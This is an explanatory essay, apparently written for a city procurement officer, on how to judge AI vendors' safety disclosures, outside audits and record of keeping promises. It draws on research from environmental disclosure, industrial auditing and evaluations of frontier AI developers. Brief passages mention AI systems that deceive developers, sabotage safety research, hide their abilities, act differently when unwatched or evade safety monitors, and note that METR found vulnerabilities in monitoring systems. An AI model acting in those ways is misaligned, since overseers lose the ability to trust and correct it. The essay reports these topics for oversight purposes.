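More environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively, particularly when they had their headquarters in countries that exposed them more to scrutiny and to global norms of openness. This supports the view that dirty companies have more reason to be open, because they attract more attention and have more to lose if someone catches them misleading the public. Researchers had disagreed about this, since one might also expect clean companies to be more open because they have less to hide.

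This is a correlation, and countries with many environmental groups and strong civil liberties differ from others in many ways that could affect company reports. The measure of damage is also rough. Trucost estimated it largely from a company's revenue in each of 464 industries, so a company rated as damaging may run its plants well but be in a polluting industry.

If the pattern holds for AI, the officer should worry more about omissions in the vendor's two-page model card than in a frontier developer's system card, which journalists and researchers read within hours of its release. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) suggests that disclosure programmes should tailor their requirements to the environments companies operate in. A city would therefore ask for more disclosure from a vendor that nobody else is watching.

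The threat of scrutiny can also make companies disclose less. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell found this effect under some conditions in a 2011 model in which an activist group may audit a company and punish it for disclosing only part of the truth.

As a simplified example, suppose a vendor has one good result that would earn it 10 in extra sales and one bad result that would cost it 15.

| The vendor publishes | No penalty | Expected penalty of 20 for a half-truth | The same penalty, and silence costs 8 |
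|---|---|---|---|
| Only the good result | **10** | −10 | −10 |
| Both results | −5 | −5 | **−5** |
| Neither | 0 | **0** | −8 |

Without a penalty, the vendor publishes the good result and hides the bad one. If critics punish half-truths, it publishes nothing, and the city loses the good result too. The vendor publishes both only if silence is also penalized, for instance because the city marks it down for every box left empty. If the loss from the bad result were only 4, the penalty for half-truths alone would be enough. This is also the best argument for pairing a ban on misleading statements with a duty to report, as SB 53 does for large developers.

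### Policies without practice

A company can also publish a policy that has little effect. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two ways this can happen. The company may not carry out the policy, or it may carry it out faithfully even though the policy does little to achieve its purpose. An outside audit can catch the first problem but will usually miss the second, as with the vendor that follows its testing procedure perfectly but has set its own pass mark at 85%.

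Joining an initiative can serve the same purpose as writing a policy. Marquis and Toffel mention companies that critics accused of "bluewashing", or joining the United Nations Global Compact to draw attention away from how they ran their business. An AI vendor's list of codes and pledges deserves the same suspicion until the vendor can say what it changed after signing.

Readers can test a policy by comparing it with evidence that is hard to fake. In *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, Wen and Guo (2026) did this to identify Chinese listed companies that exaggerated their use of AI. They first flagged companies that were in the top quarter of their industry for talking about AI but the bottom quarter for investing in it. They also looked at patents, job advertisements and computing equipment. After six experts reviewed a sample of the flagged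 cases, the resulting labels captured 91.3% of the violations that the Chinese securities regulator had confirmed.

Those companies were exaggerating capability, and nobody has shown that the method works for safety claims, but it is easy to apply to them. If the vendor claims to review every update, the officer can ask who did the last review, how many hours it took and what they found. A vendor that does review every update can answer these questions in an afternoon.

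### Claims too vague to be false

In 2020 the European Commission reviewed 150 environmental claims about products and judged that 53% gave vague, misleading or unfounded information. It found no support for 40%. In a separate check of 344 claims on company websites, consumer authorities found vague terms, such as "eco-friendly", in 37%. The authorities had picked those 344 because they looked dubious, so the figure overstates how common vagueness is in green advertising.

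The word "safe" in AI has some of the same problems. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. "Safe" and its variants appeared 27 times in 2020 and 687 times in 2024, while "ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. OpenAI tagged 52 of its research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

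Some of the increase must reflect real work, since OpenAI ran far more safety tests in 2024 than in 2020. The count measures vocabulary, so it can't separate that work from advertising. An officer who reads that an assistant is "safe by design" can't separate them either, but can ask the vendor for a number.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the most detailed record of what large AI developers leave out. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each piece of information a company discloses about its flagship model and its practices. The models date from around May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

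The average was 40.69, compared with 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, earning 32% of the points on risks and 40% on capabilities. The gap was much larger on individual indicators. When they released their models, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of risks. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, and three published evidence of how well these worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know before they trust a high score.

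Wan and colleagues suggest that developers publish capability results because these help sell a model, and leave out risk results because these can help someone sue. The railway similarly published its flattering figures and left out the awkward ones.

### How much transparency really fell

The drop from 58 to about 41 overstates how much more secretive the industry became, because a large part of it comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored. Four companies were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), and they averaged only 21.5. The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 49 in 2025, five or six points less than the year before. Their decline accounts for about a third of the 17-point fall, and the low-scoring newcomers account for most of the rest.

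Even those five or six points are hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine stayed the same. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained the model for.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to the project page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled the other reports themselves, and those scored about half as much on average, partly because companies can disclose information that outsiders can't find. Google scored 41 with a report it wrote itself, while Anthropic scored 46 with one the researchers compiled, so the five-point difference may understate how much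 more Anthropic discloses.

Still, some of the decline is real. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4.

### Why 95 points don't make a model safe

The index measures openness. IBM, for example, earned its point for risk evaluation by publishing results such as 0.81 out of 1 for avoiding leaks of personal information, and would have earned the same point with 0.41. Only ten of the 100 indicators concern the model's risks and the safeguards trained into it, so a company could in principle score 90 without disclosing anything on either subject. Other indicators, such as those on water use and the company's organisation chart, are of public interest but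 give the city no information about wrong answers on housing support.

Releasing a model's weights isn't a substitute for disclosure either. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models, and all three scored in the bottom half.

A high score is still useful to a buyer because it means that outsiders can find faults more easily and that the company was willing to let them. The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for this information because they take on some of the model's risks. Four companies are a small group, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39, but the difference does suggest that companies disclose more when customers ask.

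### Model cards and annual reports

Smaller developers show similar gaps. In a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

The 2026 survey by Chae and colleagues suggests that the gaps have narrowed, at least in what model cards mention. Of the 500 most-downloaded models, 376 had some safety-specific information in their cards, and more than half of the cards mentioned terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. But a keyword count does not distinguish a thorough test from a one-line disclaimer.

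The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much information a card contained about safety and governance. The identity of the developer mattered far more. This seems to conflict with the idea that customers bring about disclosure. The explanation may be that people who download a free model, unlike business customers, have no contract to withhold.

Chae and colleagues also point out that developers often train a model partly on another model's output and rarely disclose this in a standard way. Few buyers would think to look for this omission. If the city's vendor built its assistant on such a model, the vendor's own staff may not know where the assistant's tendencies to refuse or agree came from.

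Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, studied the world's largest listed companies, not just AI developers. They collected 539 public documents from the 100 largest and a random 100 of the next 900, and checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. A company only had to recognise that a risk existed or was relevant, yet 32% of the top 100 acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that the share for the top 1,000 is 62%.

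Readers can learn more from which risks companies acknowledged than from the totals. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Several of the risks that a panel of 272 experts had judged most severe, such as the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, were mentioned by almost no company. Companies in the roles that the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it.

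A company's silence about a risk is weak evidence about its conduct, as Saeri and colleagues accept. A company may manage a risk it never mentions, or mention one it does nothing about. A supermarket chain could also reasonably think that the global concentration of power doesn't belong in its annual report. The sample leaves out several leading developers because they weren't listed on a stock exchange.

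### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

Trucost had put a price on each pollutant, for example $31 for a tonne of greenhouse gas, so Marquis and Toffel could calculate the share of damage that a company left out. Saeri and colleagues had to use expert opinion to decide which risks mattered most. The experts may well be right about misalignment, but a company that disagrees with them isn't hiding a measured quantity.

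Measurement also seems to be part of why disclosure has changed companies' behaviour on emissions. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report the figures annually. A tonne means the same in every report, so investors and journalists can compare the figures.

AI has no such unit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability does not exist. It also describes research in which improving one quality made another worse; for example, safety gains reduced accuracy. A vendor could therefore publish a real improvement and leave out what got worse. If the vendor reports that its assistant now gives less harmful advice, the officer should ask whether it also refuses more ordinary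 questions.

The comparison works better for a single product with a narrow use. The city can count wrong answers about eligibility and weight them by the money at stake, so the vendor's omissions are about as measurable as the railway's. The comparison works worst for a frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk, where even honest experts disagree about what to count.

### Good reasons for saying nothing

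Some information about AI safety, unlike an emissions figure, can help people do harm if it is published. The exact wording that defeats a model's safety filter helps people misuse the model, and a detailed account of how a model performed on a biological weapons test may too. Customer records and residents' conversations are private. A contract may also forbid a vendor to disclose something about the model it bought, and Wan and colleagues generally gave companies the point in such cases if the companies were clear about the restriction.

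The reasons companies gave the index for withholding information vary a lot in quality. Google gave specific reasons for some indicators. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data, and that figures on computing power, combined with other disclosures, could reveal trade secrets. Anthropic used one standard sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, calling the information proprietary. Both companies may be right to withhold the information, but Google's specific reasons give readers something to examine.

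Security is a weaker excuse for leaving something out if other companies have disclosed the same thing. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think this disclosure reduces security little or not at all.

Commercial secrecy is legitimate too, since a developer that has spent years on a training method shouldn't have to share it with competitors. But it is a much better reason to withhold how a company built its model than how often the model fails. A competitor learns very little from hearing that the city's assistant gets 9% of housing questions wrong.

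### Telling a justified omission from a suspicious one

The officer can first ask whether the vendor's reason for leaving something out fits what is missing. Security may justify withholding the prompts that get past a filter, but it rarely justifies withholding the share of attempts that succeed. A real reason should also apply equally to good and bad results. If the vendor published its security score last year, when it was 98%, but calls the score confidential this year, the reason probably isn't security.

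Readers can then compare the statement with those of other vendors and with the same vendor's earlier ones. An omission that nearly every vendor makes is weak evidence about any one of them. An item that the vendor has stopped reporting is more suspicious than one it never reported, because the vendor has shown that it can produce the figure and was once willing to publish it.

| What is missing | The vendor's reason | What the officer can check | Likely reading |
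|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that defeat the safety filter | Attackers could use them | Whether the vendor gives the success rate | Justified if it does |
| Sources of the model's training data | The model's developer doesn't disclose them | Whether rival developers do (most don't) | Says little about this vendor |
| Error rate in Somali | None | Whether the vendor has ever tested in Somali | Probably untested, so the city should run a test |
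| Error rate for housing support, published last year | "We are revising our method" | Last year's figure and the new one, in confidence | Suspicious until the vendor shows both |

Asking for the missing item is usually the most useful step. The vendor can show it under a confidentiality agreement, or let an independent tester see it and report the result. Most good reasons for not publishing something would still let the vendor do one of these, but a vendor hiding a bad result has a reason to refuse both.

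Suppose that 40% of acceptable vendors and 70% of unacceptable ones leave out the error rate for housing support. The likelihood ratio of the omission is 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57, so an officer who was 60% confident that a vendor was acceptable should lower that to about 46%. Now suppose that only 4% of acceptable vendors, but 40% of unacceptable ones, leave the figure out and refuse to show it in confidence. The ratio is then 0.1, and the officer's confidence should fall from 60% to about 13%. These percentages are invented, but asking a vendor for the figure takes only one email.

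## Judge the outside auditor, with findings from audit failures

A vendor that keeps its test results private may still offer the city an outside opinion, such as a certificate or a testing firm's report. The opinion helps only if a vendor with a bad assistant would have had trouble getting it. To judge that, the officer can ask five questions about the auditor:

- Who chose it?
- Who pays it, and does the pay depend on the result?
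- What could it see?
- Does anyone recheck its work?
- Who can stop it from publishing?

In many audit markets, including the one for New York City's bias audits, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An experiment with factories in India measured the effect of this arrangement.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires an audit firm, which visits three times, measures pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The written rules were strict. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. If a plant broke the pollution limits, the regulator could close it or cut off its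 electricity.

Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concluded that auditors often skipped some readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, got the new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

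1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

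Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants were over the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, between three quarters of it and the full limit, compared with 19% in the engineers' readings. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, perhaps because an auditor who took no measurements could write down any number that passed.

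Across all the pollutants, the estimates work out roughly as follows.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Readings over the limit, according to engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Share of the auditors' passes that were genuine | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never failed a reading that should have passed. On that assumption, a pass had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 under the old system and about 7 under the new one. The form and the legal limit hadn't changed, so a reader with only the audit report could not have seen the difference.

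Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is a reason for the officer to look at the auditor's contract before the auditor's reputation.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average is also affected by a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated reduction.

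Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the new system contributed. They introduced the first three parts together and had too few plants to test them one by one. The parts also depend on each other. A higher fee does little if the plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which hints that the bonuses mattered by themselves. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

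In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney with the same method, and the regulator was willing to punish plants. AI auditing often lacks both advantages. The city is closer to Gujarat's position than a frontier developer is, because a second tester can put the same housing questions to the same assistant.

### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, but AI vendors usually choose whether to seek a certificate. The officer therefore also needs to know which vendors want one.

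In the 2000s TRUSTe sold the best-known privacy seal on the web. Benjamin Edelman, an economist at Harvard, used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites automatically, to compare sites that held the seal with sites that didn't. The tests included downloading a site's programs to look for spyware and signing up with a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites.

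This is adverse selection. A well-known shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a site that makes money by collecting email addresses gains a lot. If the certifier checks little, the second site has more reason to apply and can get the seal just as easily.

In Edelman's data, the seal multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45. If a seal for AI vendors performed as badly, an officer who was 60% confident in a vendor should be only about 40% confident after seeing it.

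One objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe were judging different things. TRUSTe mainly certified that a site had a privacy policy and followed it, and a policy can permit the site to share addresses widely. That defends TRUSTe's accuracy, but it doesn't help a visitor who took the seal to mean that the site was safe. Another objection is that simple sites have no sign-up page, so they can neither send junk mail nor have much use for a seal. Edelman repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained. (He was also an adviser to SiteAdvisor.)

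Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which screened applicants more strictly than TRUSTe, were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014, TRUSTe settled FTC allegations that it had skipped promised annual rechecks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013.

### PIP's breast implants

A certifier can do every check the rules require and still miss the fault. The French company PIP sold breast implants with a CE mark. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system and design file and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance.

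PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its file, and its staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, when it inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison.

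The auditors could have cut open an implant, or compared PIP's purchases of medical gel with the number of implants it sold. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in court that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The company says it was also a victim of the fraud.

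The EU now requires notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. An AI vendor could easily repeat PIP's trick by giving the auditor a carefully prepared copy of the assistant. The officer can ask whether the auditor tested the live web page, and whether the vendor knew in advance when the test would happen.

### The dam at Brumadinho

More access would not have helped at Brumadinho in Brazil, because the auditor already had the worrying number. The mining company Vale stored iron mine waste behind a dam there, and Brazilian rules required outside engineers to declare such dams stable. Vale hired TÜV SÜD (a separate company from TÜV Rheinland), which signed declarations in June and September 2018. The dam collapsed on January 25, 2019, and killed 270 people.

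TÜV SÜD had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly flows like a liquid. A factor of 1 means the forces holding a dam in place only just match the forces pushing on it. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In an email from May 2018, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that Vale would pressure the team to say whether they would sign if the dam didn't pass. Another engineering firm, Tractebel, had declined to sign, and Vale replaced it. In 2020 Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with homicide. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

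Surprise visits and laboratory tests would probably have exposed PIP even if PIP had kept paying its auditor. The auditor at Brumadinho would have needed a client that couldn't replace it. The declaration there also left out how narrow the safety margin was. An officer who gets a one-page certificate should therefore ask for the full report behind it, and ask whether any earlier auditor resigned, lost the job or refused to sign.

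### Safety certificates and workplace injuries

Disasters are a biased sample of audits, because people rarely write about a certified dam that holds. A fairer test compares ordinary certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel did this for OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace health and safety, since replaced by ISO 45001. Like the ISO/IEC 42001 standard used for the city's certificate, OHSAS 18001 covers a management system, and companies normally choose and pay their own certifier. They matched records from large certification companies with injury data that American workplaces report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

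Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer workplaces are more likely to apply (selection) or because getting certified makes a workplace safer (improvement). Comparing injury records from before and after certification can separate the two explanations, as in this invented example.

| Injuries per 100 workers | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces that got the certificate | 4.0 | 3.0 |
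| Similar workplaces without it | 5.0 | 4.8 |

After certification, the certified workplaces have 1.8 fewer injuries than the others. They already had 1.0 fewer the year before, so that part of the gap is selection. Injuries fell by 1.0 at the certified workplaces and by 0.2 at the others, and the difference of 0.8 is an estimate of the improvement. To make the comparison fairer, researchers match each certified workplace with uncertified ones that had similar characteristics and injury records beforehand.

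Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. So a certificate can be informative even when the audited company pays for it. The 20% estimate could be too high, because a company that hires a strict new safety manager may apply for the certificate the same year, and the estimate would then include the manager's effect.

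A buyer choosing between suppliers doesn't need to know whether certification improves suppliers or safer suppliers choose to get certified, because either effect makes the certified supplier the safer choice. The difference matters to a city that makes the certificate compulsory, because once every vendor has to get one, it no longer shows which vendors chose to. The city can then count only on the improvement that certification itself causes.

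One likely reason OHSAS 18001 did so much better than TRUSTe's seal is that it is harder for a badly run company to earn, since a workplace has to build a management system and have auditors on site. Another is that employers already knew a great deal about preventing injuries, so a company that followed the procedures was doing things that work. Nobody has yet run a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001, and the methods for preventing wrong answers from AI are much newer than workplace guard rails. The injury study is still the best argument for giving the vendor's certificate some weight.

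### METR's access to Anthropic

Outside evaluation of frontier developers is mostly voluntary, and its terms changed quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was getting employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams.

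METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic also decides what falls into these categories. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *Anthropic opens employee-like access to outside AI oversight bodies* (2026), reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their employees.

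These terms improve on earlier ones. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with four developers. None of them could block the report, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. A company that disliked the direction of the work could have left without readers knowing, much as some employers in New York paid for a bias audit and then did not publish it. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

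Two of METR's reviews from the autumn show how access and openness can conflict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

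METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

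An evaluator that sees more confidential material has more to leave out of its report. METR probably knew much more in the second case, but its readers have to take more on trust. They know this because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If METR had been required to keep the redactions secret, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the evidence.

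### Whether METR is independent enough

An auditor's approval means more if the auditor sometimes withholds it in public, as METR has. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR published an updated review along with the original and expected Anthropic to revise the report. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models in use in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

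SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because it isn't really independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself.

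The Gujarat experiment can't show whether friendships affect auditors' judgment, because it changed only their pay and supervision. METR's public disagreements are some evidence that it doesn't simply approve what its friends do. But they don't show that it would publish a finding that threatened Anthropic's business, and readers can't easily test that in advance. Staffing may be the easiest problem to fix, since METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

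Gyges's third objection, that access can be revoked, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can decide whom to let in, while a bank can't send its examiners away. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of entry would answer the objection better than any promise from the company.

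### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Anthropic's other large arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator that will attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money, which isn't available yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

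A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The firm could afford to lose the contract, but the partner who runs it might be more reluctant to risk it. Accenture has also built its programming work around Claude, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the funding problem, but a critical report from Accenture would be stronger evidence than a favourable one.

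### Auditing without an agreed standard

An independent auditor also needs something definite to check. In Gujarat, auditors checked against a limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI developers, because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on them.

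If Cotra is right, an outside report on catastrophic risk is closer to an expert opinion than to a measurement. METR's account of the October assessment supports this. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Two honest evaluators could read the same evidence and disagree. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because outside experts can't form their own view of evidence they haven't seen.

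Some of METR's work has clearer outcomes because it finds vulnerabilities that the company can reproduce and fix. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In the autumn METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI and again found new ones.

### Graded levels of audit

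An audit can mean a week of reading documents or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show the difference. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their information. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously, using methods that should work even if it is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

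A label like this would have been useful on PIP's implants. The audit behind their CE mark could catch disorganization but not determined fraud, and surgeons couldn't learn this from the box. The levels don't remove the other problems, because a company could still choose and pay its auditor even at a high level. Buyers may also mistake the number for a safety score, when it describes only how thorough the audit was.

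How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. To find out how often the city's assistant gives wrong answers, a tester needs only the web page and a good set of questions. To find out whether the vendor tested each update before release, an auditor needs internal records and staff to interview. To find out whether a model would behave differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching, an auditor may also need to examine its internal workings. Reviewers also need skills suited to the system they assess, as Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, warned in comments cited by EconoTimes.

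### The auditor behind the city's certificate

The vendor chose its ISO/IEC 42001 certification body, pays it, and can pick another when the certificate expires. If the certification body is accredited, an accreditor reviews its work from time to time, which provides a modest check. The detailed audit report goes to the vendor, which decides who else may read it. The officer can ask the vendor for that report, including every shortcoming the auditor found. The officer can also ask the certification body how many applicants it turned down last year.

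The city can copy much of the Gujarat system at small scale to check the assistant's answers. It chooses the tester itself, pays a flat fee and has the results sent to the city first. It also tells the tester in advance that it will hire a second one to put 100 fresh questions of the same kind to the assistant. Suppose the first tester reports that 4% of answers are wrong and the second finds 9 wrong out of 100. If the true rate were 4%, the second tester would find nine or more errors only about 2% of the time. The city should therefore have someone compare how the two testers graded before it relies on either figure.

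## Compare the statement with the company's record

Two testers can determine how often the assistant gives wrong answers this month, but not what the vendor will do next year, after it has changed the assistant a dozen times. To judge that, the officer has to rely partly on whether the vendor has kept its promises so far, and companies rarely write promises that anyone can check.

### Promises with a date and a visible result

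Suppose the vendor has claimed for a year that it "rigorously tests" its assistant. The officer asks what that means, and the vendor replies that it runs a fixed set of 400 questions before every update. This version sets a deadline, before each update, and produces a test report the officer can check. If the vendor released 24 updates last year and can produce 21 reports, three of them dated after the release, it kept the promise for 18 of the 24 updates, or 75%.

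A company can get a perfect record by making only promises that are easy to keep, so the officer should give most weight to promises that a careless vendor would probably have broken.

OpenAI's promises vary widely in quality. Its *Preparedness Framework* is the company's own policy for the most serious risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* followed on May 28, 2026 and describes how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The first promise below comes from a third document, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

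| Promise | When it falls due | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish findings under the Preparedness Framework with each frontier model | At launch | Yes, by looking for them |
| Publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, with reasons | Within 30 days | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until OpenAI has specified standards for its safeguards | When the model reaches that level | Partly, because only OpenAI knows when that happened and what work stopped |
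| Reassess the Frontier Governance Framework at least every 12 months | By January 2027 under SB 53 | No, because OpenAI hasn't promised to publish the assessment |
| Estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" | No date | No, because OpenAI decides when it is practicable |

OpenAI has kept the first promise for the models discussed below. The arguments have been about promises that are harder to check.

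### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous sentence

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards at this risk level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place.

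OpenAI had already answered in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability alone triggers the safeguards. It explained that it had meant High capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

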